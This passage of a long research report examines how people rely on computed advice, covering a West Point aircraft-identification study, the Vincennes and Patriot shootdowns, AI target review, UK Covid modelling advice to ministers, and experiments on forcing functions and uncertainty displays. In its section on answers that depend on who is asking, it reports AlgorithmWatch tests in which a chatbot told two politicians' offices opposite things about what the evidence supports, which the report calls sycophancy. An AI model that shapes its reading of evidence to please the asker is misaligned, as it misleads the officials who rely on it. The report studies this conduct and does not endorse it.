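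- The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, or 3,510 in all. About 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580. The study counts 1,592.
- The 236 cadets had 1,180 easier rounds, about 44% of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 520. The study counts 516.

These totals therefore cover every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. The AI was right in about half of these rounds, roughly 800 for the public and 260 for the cadets. Of those, the study classifies 718 for the public and 229 for the cadets as rejections, or roughly nine out of ten.

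The study almost certainly overstates how often cadets rejected correct advice, because it counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. A cadet who answered "friendly", saw the AI agree and kept the answer was recorded as rejecting correct advice. Most cadets would already have had the right answer. If they were as accurate in these rounds as during practice, about 200 of their 229 recorded rejections were agreement. They were probably somewhat less accurate under time pressure, so the number of real rejections is unknown.

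The close match between the two groups is also mostly a result of arithmetic. When half the advice is right and people rarely switch, the figure will be a little under 50% for almost any group.

The over-reliance figures have a similar flaw, but correcting it makes the cadets look better. Only people who start out right can be led into a mistake by wrong advice, and cadets probably started out right more often. If participants' initial answers were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice changed about 10% of the cadets' right answers and about 35% of the public's, which corresponds to a relative self-reliance of roughly 0.90 for cadets and 0.65 for the public. Relative AI reliance, which would reveal under-reliance, can't be calculated because the published counts don't include how many participants started out wrong and then saw correct advice.

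### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the events from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

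The flight took off from an airport that Iran's military also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator queried the aircraft's transponder and got back a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from another aircraft, because the operator had aimed the query at the airport and it did not follow the airliner unless moved by hand. The code did not appear again, and Aegis itself recorded only a code of the kind airliners use. But the crew labelled the aircraft an F-14 on the ship's large display. When one officer said it might be a commercial flight, the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment, but the label stayed.

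The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up most of his attention. In the last half-minute or so, he heard that the aircraft was losing altitude, when it was above 12,000 feet and still climbing. The officer who passed on these reports could have seen the true altitude on his console, but he told investigators he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him. The large display the captain was watching could not show altitude in real time.

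Lack of time can't fully explain this, since a glance at the console would have been enough. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way dismisses information that doesn't fit. The crew had heard warnings of a possible attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to that airport.

The investigating admiral concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. The crew had correct readings and drew the wrong conclusion from them, but this was not under-reliance on advice, because Aegis had not given them an identification to reject. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that the system could not determine what type of aircraft it was tracking, so people had to judge that themselves.

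The system may also have contributed to the confusion. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, explains that the airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131 during the flight, and that the computer gave the old number to a US Navy jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The investigation's timeline fits this account, with 4474 attached to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was flying at about 385. So the crew may have ignored correct data about one aircraft partly because they trusted a track number that now belonged to another.

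The captain of the *Sides*, a nearby frigate, also had a chance to correct the mistake. He saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily and emitting none of an F-14's signals, and decided it was an airliner. According to Cox, he didn't report this because he assumed the *Vincennes*, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture. He overestimated a system he wasn't using, and experiments on single users can't detect that kind of over-reliance.

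Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Crowe doubted that correct reports would have been decisive in so short a time. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report may have been pivotal.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet in separate accidents, killing three people. The software that is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles made the first error, and Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to its failures. They add that the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings, and they describe the result as a cascade of human and machine failures.

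Telling crews to trust the system more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot accidents more likely, and telling them to trust their own judgement could have had the opposite effect. The *Vincennes* crew needed to check a number already on the screen, whereas a Patriot crew whose software had misclassified a jet needed information from another source and time to get it.

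The Patriot crews' reliance followed their organization's normal practice, so the bias of individual operators doesn't fully explain it. The West Point study acknowledges that procedures can direct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, and that its experiment couldn't test for this. Accidents are also a biased sample, because when a crew accepts a correct classification and shoots down a real missile, nobody investigates whether they should have checked it first.

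### Time to review AI-generated targets

Newer military systems search intelligence data and recommend targets to strike. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of one such system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the system. The difference was largest when many civilians might be harmed and disappeared when participants got more detailed information.

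Shereshevsky says the study found no automation bias. But its comparison with human advice, like the one in the Dutch experiments on teacher evaluations, can't rule out that people defer too much to both. And the lower approval rate for AI recommendations doesn't mean that personnel rejected good ones, since some of the strikes they approved on human advice may have been mistakes. Simulations of lethal-force decisions described by the Australian Army Research Centre also suggest that people may ignore an AI tool's data entirely.

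Experiments like these leave out the number of recommendations waiting for review. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by comparing a human-led process that might identify 100 targets in a year with an AI system that could produce 50 in a day. Suppose one team reviews them all, working eight hours a day for 250 days a year. It would have two and a half working days for each target under the human-led process and less than ten minutes under the AI system. To give each target the same review time as before, an army would need well over a hundred times as many reviewers.

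There is little evidence about how long people actually take. In a comment under Schneier's post, a reader quotes the paper's passage on Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza. The passage cites reports that many operators approved Lavender's recommendations in as little as 20 seconds. Shereshevsky also mentions more recent reports that such systems played a central role in US and Israeli operations against Iran, but we can't infer from heavy use how long anyone spent on each recommendation.

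Participants had less than twenty seconds to identify an aircraft, but they only had to compare a few shapes. It is hard to see how anyone could check the intelligence behind a strike in twenty seconds unless someone else had already checked it. The reports are still consistent with the experiments, because a soldier who prefers a human source may approve a recommendation quickly when dozens more are waiting. Judging whether the quick approvals were over-reliance would also require knowing how many of the recommendations were wrong.

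## Ministers advised by epidemic models and chatbots

A minister in a pandemic usually has days to decide, while the captain of the *Vincennes* had less than four minutes. But the minister can't check a projection by looking at another screen, as the captain could have checked the altitude on a nearby console. During Covid-19, university teams in the United Kingdom ran epidemic models, and a committee called SPI-M-O compared the results. A larger group, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), combined them with advice from other sciences. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, then briefed Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister. Several groups of people had decided how to present a number before Johnson heard it.

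*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) gives the fullest account of how ministers interpreted these numbers. It is a report of the public inquiry that Hallett chairs into the UK's handling of the pandemic.

### How uncertainty reached ministers

SAGE's official written advice was its minutes, which gave a single consensus view. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, defended this practice to the Inquiry. He thought a prime minister who heard conflicting opinions would ask which expert to believe, then decide based on one person's view. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part in SPI-M-O, objected that a single view gives ministers too few options and that minority opinions did not always reach them.

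Hallett mostly sides with Van-Tam but thinks the minutes should have stated how confident the group was. Some minutes did, but most did not, and Whitty agreed that SAGE should have stated its confidence consistently from the start. He and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed Johnson in person, but this helped only people who were in the room or saw a record of the briefing.

Vallance's private notes from 2020 say Johnson also found the difference between absolute and relative risk "almost impossible to understand" and "just couldn't get" doubling times. Vallance did not think Johnson was unusual in this. If infections double every two days, a week's delay multiplies them by about eleven, so a minister who expects them to rise by the same number each day will badly underestimate the effect of waiting.

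Most ministers could not question the modellers directly. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's First Minister, set up a separate advisory group partly for that reason. Whitty and Vallance also avoided telling SAGE what ministers had said, which protected its independence, but one SAGE adviser said its work "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". At Johns Hopkins, developers changed the sepsis alerts because clinicians complained about them. Modellers who never heard how ministers had understood a chart could not improve it in the same way.

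In its submission to the Inquiry, GO-Science (2024), the office that supports the chief scientific adviser, calls the overall structure "sound and effective", and Hallett also thinks SAGE worked well. Both may be right about the quality of the science, but good advice can still mislead someone who doesn't understand it.

### March 2020

On 16 March 2020, Imperial College London published projections of about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything, and about 250,000 if the government only slowed the epidemic. The government introduced advisory restrictions that day and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

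The modellers paid little attention to lockdowns until the middle of that month. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), a blog post that reproduces part of the Inquiry's summary, explains that ministers had not told SAGE clearly what they were trying to achieve. SAGE's participants assumed a lockdown would be unacceptable and did not model one. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O should have spent more time on such measures in early March.

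The decision doesn't fit the table of reliance, because ministers can't accept or reject advice about an option that nobody has examined. It most resembles an error of omission, since a minister who doesn't see a lockdown among the scenarios may conclude that a lockdown isn't a serious option.

The Inquiry accepted an estimate that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000 (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2025). This figure also comes from a model and covers deaths only up to 1 July 2020. It depends on how people would have behaved under rules that did not yet exist, which Hallett's report says epidemic models handle poorly. An earlier lockdown would very likely have saved lives that spring, but the number is much less certain.

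Dominic Cummings, Johnson's adviser at the time, rejects the Inquiry's account. According to the BBC, he says it conceals that scientists "were completely wrong" on most of the big questions in early 2020. If he is right even about lockdowns alone, ministers in the first days of March needed to ask which options their advisers had left out, and telling them to trust those advisers more would not have helped.

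Ministers told the public that they were "following the science", or words to that effect, at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April. Whitty thought the phrase could be misleading, because the decisions also depended on economic, social and political judgements. The phrase is also poor evidence that ministers relied on the advice, since they may use it whether or not the advice affected their decisions.

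### The slide of 31 October 2020

In the autumn, SAGE recommended a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections down. Johnson rejected it and chose weaker measures that SAGE had warned were unlikely to work, including a limit of six people at gatherings. According to East Devon Watch, the Inquiry concludes that he should have ordered the circuit breaker in late September or early October, and that this could have shortened the second lockdown or perhaps avoided it.

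On 20 September, Johnson held a meeting with scientists who disagreed with the mainstream advice. If the Inquiry is right, he under-relied on that advice after seeking a second opinion.

On 31 October the government announced a four-week lockdown for England, starting on 5 November. At the press conference, Vallance showed a slide with several scenarios for the winter if nothing changed. In one, deaths reached about 4,000 a day. Two days later, a Daily Mail headline, preserved in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *INQ000212171* (2023), said that figure might be five times too high and had "already been proved wrong" when the government showed it.

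The modellers reply that a scenario is not a forecast. A forecast estimates what will happen, such as next week's case numbers, while a scenario works out what would happen under stated assumptions, such as no new restrictions. The UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) were labelled "scenarios - not predictions or forecasts", but Whitty told the Inquiry that people often read scenarios as predictions anyway. These were also draft worst-case scenarios, meant to show how bad things could realistically get without countermeasures. The country then locked down, so deaths staying below 4,000 a day doesn't show that the scenario was wrong.

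That reply is correct about the future part of the curve, but it doesn't cover the part that had already passed. A scenario drawn up several weeks before a press conference includes figures for deaths in those weeks. If actual deaths have been far below the curve, one of its assumptions is wrong, and its peak deserves little weight. The label "not a forecast" doesn't warn viewers of this, so they would also need to know when the modellers made the scenario and how it compared with deaths since then.

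Two other slides contained a separate mistake. They showed SPI-M-O's projections for the next six weeks, and the government reissued them three days later with lower upper limits:

| Upper end of the projection for early December, per day | As first shown | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions in England | Nearly 9,000 | Just over 6,000 |
| Deaths in England | 1,500 | About 1,000 |

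The admissions figures come from AOL's *Government criticised after errors emerge in key Covid-19 projections* (2020) and the deaths from The Week's *Coronavirus*. According to a note on the corrected slides, the error affected only the range around the projections and not the insights from them. That is reasonable for someone who looked at the middle of the range, but anyone who wanted to know how bad December might get had seen numbers about 50% too high.

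The bad slide may have had little influence on the decision to lock down. Hallett says the government used the scenarios to help justify the lockdown publicly, which is different from relying on them to make the decision. By her account, experts had recommended a lockdown on better grounds weeks earlier. The modellers took the blame afterwards, when newspapers and politicians compared the scenarios with what had happened. Some ministers may have trusted the next set of scenarios less as a result, though there is no direct evidence of this.

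### Omicron in December 2021

In late 2021 a new variant, Omicron, began to spread much faster than its predecessor, Delta. By 16 December, infections in England were doubling about every two days and hundreds of thousands of people were almost certainly catching it each day, according to the *SAGE 99 minutes* (2021). A briefing that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published as evidence worked out what this might mean for hospitals:

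- The estimate for 12 December was 77,856 infections that were probably Omicron.
- Infections were growing by 40% a day, so four days later there would be about 300,000.
- During the recent Delta wave, 0.78% of infected people had gone to hospital. If Omicron was equally severe, the infections of that one day would lead to about 2,300 admissions.

The third step was the weakest, because nobody yet knew how severe Omicron was. According to a UK government summary of the modelling, the scenarios put Omicron's severity at 10% to 100% of Delta's. That range alone would put the admissions between 230 and 2,300.

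The model was still useful despite such a wide range. At 40% growth a day, infections increase tenfold in about a week. So even if Omicron were only a tenth as severe as Delta, daily admissions would reach the same level about a week later than if it were equally severe, unless growth slowed. That is a good reason to worry about a fast-growing variant before its severity is known.

Growth then appeared to slow. SPI-M-O had several possible explanations but could not tell which were correct. It also pointed out that Omicron would put four times as many people in hospital if it were 20% less severe than Delta than if it were 80% less severe, and that the two cases would require very different policies. Ministers had to decide before they knew which figure was closer to the truth.

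The modellers communicated this uncertainty much better than in March 2020. SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) set out what ministers could and could not infer from the scenarios, and used standard wording for probabilities. In *Warwick Omicron Modelling*, Dyson and Keeling (2021) compared keeping the restrictions already in force with returning to the rules of spring 2021, or adopting measures with half their effect. They modelled two start dates and three end dates for the tougher rules, so ministers could see what a few days' delay might do. They also warned that people might not behave as they had in the spring.

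Ministers imposed no further restrictions in England, although The Spectator's *The Covid Inquiry is a case study in how not to learn* says Britain came very close to a lockdown. The pressure on hospitals was well below the most alarming scenarios, but the Inquiry counts more than 30,000 deaths in the Omicron period, according to East Devon Watch.

The scenarios included low severity, so the mild outcome does not show that they were wrong. They were also not advice to lock down, so ministers who decided against new restrictions were not rejecting advice. Ministers may have got a tolerable result because they judged the odds well or because they were lucky. Guo and colleagues recommend judging a decision by the information available at the time, which here would require knowing how likely ministers thought each level of severity was and how much harm they expected from new restrictions.

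### Who chooses the scenarios

SPI-M-O's *Summary of modelling on scenario for easing restrictions, 7 February 2021* (2021) states that the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, commissioned its scenarios. This is sensible, because modellers have limited time and ministers know which policies they are considering. But it lets the people who receive the advice strongly influence what it can contain. If a minister asks only about reopening in March or April, the results can't show that May would be better.

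In March 2020 the problem was a question that ministers had not asked, but later the government asked too many. Vallance told the Inquiry that the government often wanted more detail than the evidence could support, and that requests to model very specific options overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Catherine Noakes, who chaired another SAGE group, recalled requests with "almost impossible timescales".

Hallett recommends that governments screen their requests and tell scientists their strategy and objectives. From December 2020, the head of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce attended SPI-M-O meetings, which gave the modellers a better idea of "what could be conceivable policy". That probably saved them much wasted work, but it could also lead them to leave out policies they think ministers won't consider. They had neglected lockdowns in March 2020 because they thought such a policy was not conceivable.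 One protection is to let modellers choose some scenarios themselves. SPI-M-O's members often did so, and Scotland's advisory group offered unrequested advice eight times.

Someone could also commission only the scenarios that favour a policy already chosen, much as a doctor might pick the menu entry that gets a scan approved. Hallett's chapter on scientific advice does not show that ministers did this deliberately.

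The commissions also left out most of the economics. Ministers needed to know what action would cost to apply the threshold rule, but economic costs were outside SAGE's remit. The Treasury, which was responsible for assessing them, said it could not meaningfully model the overall economic cost of a lockdown. Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser, explained that too much depended on the virus and people's behaviour. These difficulties were real, but the epidemic modellers still produced scenarios despite facing similar ones.

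In September 2020, a briefing paper advised the Chancellor, the finance minister, to "push back strongly" against the circuit breaker. The paper called the circuit breaker's economic effects "catastrophic" but did not analyse the cost of going without one. A month later Johnson was still asking for "some SERIOUS economic analysis". He had a chart of projected deaths but nothing comparable for the economy, and better modelling of the epidemic would not have provided it.

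The Treasury eventually got its own epidemic model in January 2021, when the government gave departments a simplified "toy model" to help officials understand how infections spread and ask better questions. The Treasury modified it, and Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, worried that officials would use it to make decisions. She had already found serious flaws in another Treasury model and had no confidence in the department's ability to alter this one. McLean at least knew about the changes, whereas a minister may get an answer from a chatbot that no specialist ever sees.

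### Ministers who use chatbots

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots, especially Claude, for one to two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot some loose ideas, asks it to organize them and add two or three more, thinks about the result and asks again, usually four or five times. When the campaign group AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom-of-information rules, the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister, according to the group's report *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026).

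Both statements could be literally true if the ministry counts this as private use. But a minister's thoughts about policy are part of the job, as Marsh points out. Wildberger's habit also makes his reliance on the chatbot very hard to measure. After five rounds, some ideas will be his, some the chatbot's and some a mixture. Unless he wrote down his own view beforehand, nobody can tell how much it changed.

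There is little other evidence of what ministers ask chatbots. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. There were seven, including a request for podcasts to appear on and a question about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

Marsh also mentions a suspected case of chatbot advice becoming policy. After the Trump administration announced tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind them and found that several chatbots suggested the same one. Marsh calls the link unprovable, and the resemblance alone is weak evidence, because an official could have thought of a simple formula without a chatbot. Similarly, the Spanish family doctors often made the same mistakes as an assistant whose suggestions they couldn't see.

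*Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, considers how chatbots change the flow of advice to ministers. Traditionally, a minister who wants to learn about a subject asks officials, who decide what to include in their advice, and the minister's private office decides what is important enough to pass on. Now the minister can also ask a chatbot and get an answer in seconds.

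The institute sees a benefit in this, because a better-informed minister can challenge officials more effectively. But a minister may also become attached to superficial points from a chatbot, making it harder for officials to give good advice. Which effect is stronger will depend on how often officials are right when they and the minister disagree. A minister who had used a chatbot in early March 2020 might have asked why nobody had modelled a lockdown, but might equally have argued confidently that lockdowns don't work.

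Chatbots also affect the advice that officials write. A recommendation usually involves a choice between competing aims, such as lower prices and cleaner energy, and senior officials and ministers normally question the person who made that choice. An official who didn't notice the choice in a chatbot's first draft can't explain it. The institute worries that such drafts could also contain assumptions that conflict with the minister's views. These risks are plausible, but the paper does not measure how often they occur.

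Officials may not always say when they have used a chatbot. Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior Australian public servants for *The future of Generative AI in policy work*. Some staff who had learned to use free chatbots on their own devices then used them at work without authorization, or even where this was prohibited. Some senior officials were reluctant to engage with the tools, and their unfamiliarity made it harder for them to oversee other people's use. The researchers looked for people who knew about AI in policy work, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is.

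### Answers that depend on who is asking

Official guidance often tells staff to give a chatbot context, for example by naming the minister they are briefing. AlgorithmWatch tested whether this changes the answer. In one test, a user posing as a policy analyst asked a model to reply to two emails about AI regulation. One came from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right leader who is now Chancellor. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported.

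The model concluded that the evidence favoured strong regulation in its reply for Esken but caution about regulation in its reply for Merz, with medium confidence both times. The evidence can't favour both, and an official who saw only one reply would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails differed in other ways too. Esken's said her office supported strong regulation, and Merz's said his was worried about its costs. The prompt also told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, who wanted help with testimony. The model may have responded to the names, to the stated opinions or to both, so the example doesn't show that a name alone would have had the same effect. The reversal still looks like sycophancy, and real requests from a minister's office will often reveal what the minister thinks.

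A second test was better controlled because it changed only the source of an argument. The model rated the strength of a short case for nuclear power on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.78 when the prompt attributed the argument to an economics institute at a Swiss university, and 0.58 when it attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model gave the lower score because the argument was implausible coming from the foundation. Many people would instead rate it higher, since an argument that persuades its usual opponents may be unusually strong. An official would not discover the effect of the source by checking the facts in either answer.

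These tests were exploratory. The researchers invented the prompts because they could not get real ones, and they used language models to help assess the answers. They did not try to estimate how often such reversals happen. In some cases similar changes made no difference, and in others the model detected that the prompt was inviting it to support a particular view. The tests examined only what chatbots write, not whether an official would believe the answer, or would ask the question a second way and notice the contradiction.

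If the effect is common, it could be worse in a government than for a single user. Marsh warns that officials who phrase their questions in similar ways may get similar answers, and their agreement may then look like consensus. If five departments ask the same model what evidence supports the minister's plan, the minister would learn little more from five favourable replies than from one. SAGE's consensus, though flawed, came from teams that had built separate models and argued over the results.

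### Experiments with policymakers

Very few experiments show how senior policymakers respond to AI advice. The closest ones involve Israeli military personnel, West Point cadets and Dutch civil servants, none of whom were advising a minister in a crisis.

A trial in Sri Lanka will study people closer to the top of government: about 60 middle-ranking and senior officials who draft or review policy documents (de Silva 2026, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*). Half, chosen at random, will get access to an AI platform that searches government papers and evaluations of development projects, summarizes them and links its findings to the original documents. Access is planned from September 2026 to September 2027. The trial's registration describes the effect of such systems on the use of evidence in policymaking as "untested".

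With 30 officials in each group, the trial can reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.73 standard deviations. An effect of that size would mean that the average official with the platform scores higher than about 77% of those without it. The trial could easily miss a modest but useful improvement.

The trial's main outcomes are the officials' attitudes to evidence and to AI, measured by a questionnaire, and their use of evidence in practice, measured by a single question. The researchers will also look for research evidence in the policy documents officials write. None of these measures records whether an official accepted a wrong answer from the platform or rejected a right one. An official who cites more studies because the platform found them would count as a success even if the platform had summarized them badly.

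## Which design and institutional factors predict calibrated reliance

Hardly anyone has measured whether ministers follow correct AI advice and reject wrong advice, so evidence on what might help them do this must come mostly from people in other jobs. The table compares eight kinds of computed advice.

| Adviser | User | Main failure | What helped | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-safety alerts | Prescribers | Ignored many of the few alerts that mattered | Shorter lists, and pharmacists who screened alerts | Fairly strong: randomized trials, though few could detect harm to patients |
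| Mammogram software | Radiologists | Overlooked cancers that the software left unmarked | Using the software to choose which scans got a second reader | Strong for the overall benefit, moderate for the failure |
| Sepsis warnings | Nurses and physicians | Left warnings unanswered | A required response, and signs that staff could check at the bedside | Moderate: one large randomized trial of a whole package |
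| Imaging-order checks | Doctors ordering scans | Mostly kept their orders, and may have slanted some answers | Banning free text, which got more orders scored | Strong that the effect was small, weak on gaming |
| Chatbots | Physicians | Rejected many right corrections and followed planted errors | Ratings of each answer by other models | Moderate: randomized trials, mostly on written cases |
| Chatbots and risk scores | Caseworkers and judges | Rejected advice that was better than their own judgement | Outside information to compare with a score | Moderate: one experiment with caseworkers, otherwise mostly official records |
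| Aircraft identification and target recommendations | Military personnel | Followed wrong advice and misread correct data | Possibly skill at the task | Weak: survey experiments and accident reports |
| Epidemic models and chatbots | Ministers | Misread scenarios and never saw some options | Clearer statements of uncertainty (effect untested) | Weak: testimony and documents |

Under-reliance looks like the more common failure partly because of what researchers looked for. Wrong advice misled people in nearly every experiment that included enough of it. The cases also differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which feature affected reliance. Experiments that change one feature at a time can show this, although many used online volunteers rather than professionals.

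### Precise warnings and easy checks

People have good reason to ignore warnings that are usually false, so rarer and more accurate warnings should reduce under-reliance. The best evidence for this is the Dutch trial of a short list of drug alerts in intensive care. But precision isn't enough, since clinicians in Nairobi disregarded much of AI Consult's sound advice. Precision may also increase over-reliance, because people who rarely see a system fail have less reason to look for its mistakes.

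*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested how the effort of checking an AI's advice affects over-reliance. Online volunteers had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's supposed path through the maze, which went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong.

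In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Seeing the path made no clear difference in smaller mazes, probably because people could solve those without much help. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") didn't help even in the largest mazes, because the directions were hard work to follow. In one version, the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version.

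These explanations were unusually helpful because every wrong suggestion included something visibly impossible. A chatbot can give a plausible argument for a wrong answer without any such sign of the error. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only if they let people verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes this easy.

This may be why a drug reference one click away did so little for the Australian medical students. They had to open the reference, read it and decide whether it settled the question, whereas anyone can see at once that a line crosses a wall in a maze. Advice that is easy to check could also reduce under-reliance, because people have less reason to reject a suggestion they can confirm is right. Overall accuracy did improve in the largest mazes, though Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

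### Who judges first

Making people commit to an answer before they see an AI's suggestion is one way to stop them from copying it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this with 199 people online. Participants saw a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others faced one of three obstacles, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions. They had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient:

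- 64% of answers followed it if the suggestion appeared immediately, and 48% if there was an obstacle;
- 8% of answers were right if the suggestion appeared immediately, and 27% if there was an obstacle;
- 49% of answers were right among people who had no AI at all.

The obstacles therefore reduced over-reliance, but much of it remained. Answering first worked no better than clicking or waiting, so pausing may matter as much as committing to an answer.

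Overall accuracy didn't improve. Participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with an obstacle and 56% without one. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that when the AI was right, the obstacles lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67%. In general, an obstacle raises accuracy only if

*w* × *G* > (1 − *w*) × *L*

where *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, *G* is the gain in accuracy when the advice is wrong and *L* is the loss when it is right. With a gain of 19 points and a loss of 5, the obstacles would break even with an AI that is wrong about 21% of the time. If it were wrong only 5% of the time, they would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. The loss is a rough estimate and could be close to zero, but even a small loss outweighs the gain once an AI is accurate enough.

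This could explain why physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues made better decisions about the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. The AI was usually better than they were, so copying it tended to help. Everett and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, so their trial can't test this explanation.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports a similar trade-off: people who judge before seeing the AI's advice are less likely to follow it when it is wrong, but experts who do so make less use of an AI that is more accurate than they are. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Judging first improved people's reliance on the AI but did not necessarily help them tell which of its predictions were better than their own. Judging first therefore suits people who follow an AI too often, but may harm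 those who already follow it too rarely.

Being more critical of an AI doesn't guarantee better decisions either. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared radiologists who gave a second opinion after an AI with radiologists who did so after a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given that opinion. Yet final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI and 85.0% without it, because the AI raised more false alarms and the radiologists did not catch enough of them.

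*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse. In the meal experiment, the participants who most wanted to keep using the system tended to do worst when it was wrong. An agency that chooses the version its staff like best could therefore end up with the one that misleads them most.

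### Displayed uncertainty

An AI that shows its confidence in each answer could reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, but only if its confidence is lower when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and its user is right 70% of the time. If it shows 80% confidence in every answer, the user should always follow it and will be right 80% of the time. If it shows 98% confidence in half of its answers and 62% in the rest, and both figures are accurate, the user can follow the first half, ignore the second, and be right 84% of the time.

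Experimental results are mixed. In one version of the meal experiment, displaying the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference. But physicians who saw a traffic light for each ChatGPT recommendation did better than those who didn't. The first group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was in general, so the traffic light may not explain the whole difference.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied uncertainty that users could not see. A selective US university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each of 19,545 applicants, based on a prediction of whether the university would admit them. The researchers had built two models that were about equally accurate but scored 73% of applicants differently. The officers saw only one of the two scores, chosen at random.

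Among applicants whose scores differed, those whose higher score was displayed were 0.42 percentage points more likely to get in, which could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of score made little difference. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so displaying the higher score could have raised an applicant's chances by as much as a quarter.

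Even if it had no effect, this would not be evidence of calibrated reliance, because officers who ignored every score would have produced the same result. The experiment also can't show what officers would have done if they had known the models disagreed.

### Prompts to reflect

An AI can also ask questions that help people think, instead of giving an answer. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested this with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants faced scenarios designed to trigger common biases. Some had no AI, some had to consult a chatbot that gave advice, and some had to consult one that mostly asked questions. In another group, consulting the chatbot was optional.

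| Size of the bias | No AI | Chatbot that advised | Chatbot that asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a worse venue because of money already spent | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Choosing a worse taxi route after bad luck on the better one | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Shift in estimated daily US births after seeing a random high number instead of a low one | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
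| Abandoning the cheap subscription when a useless third option appears | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |

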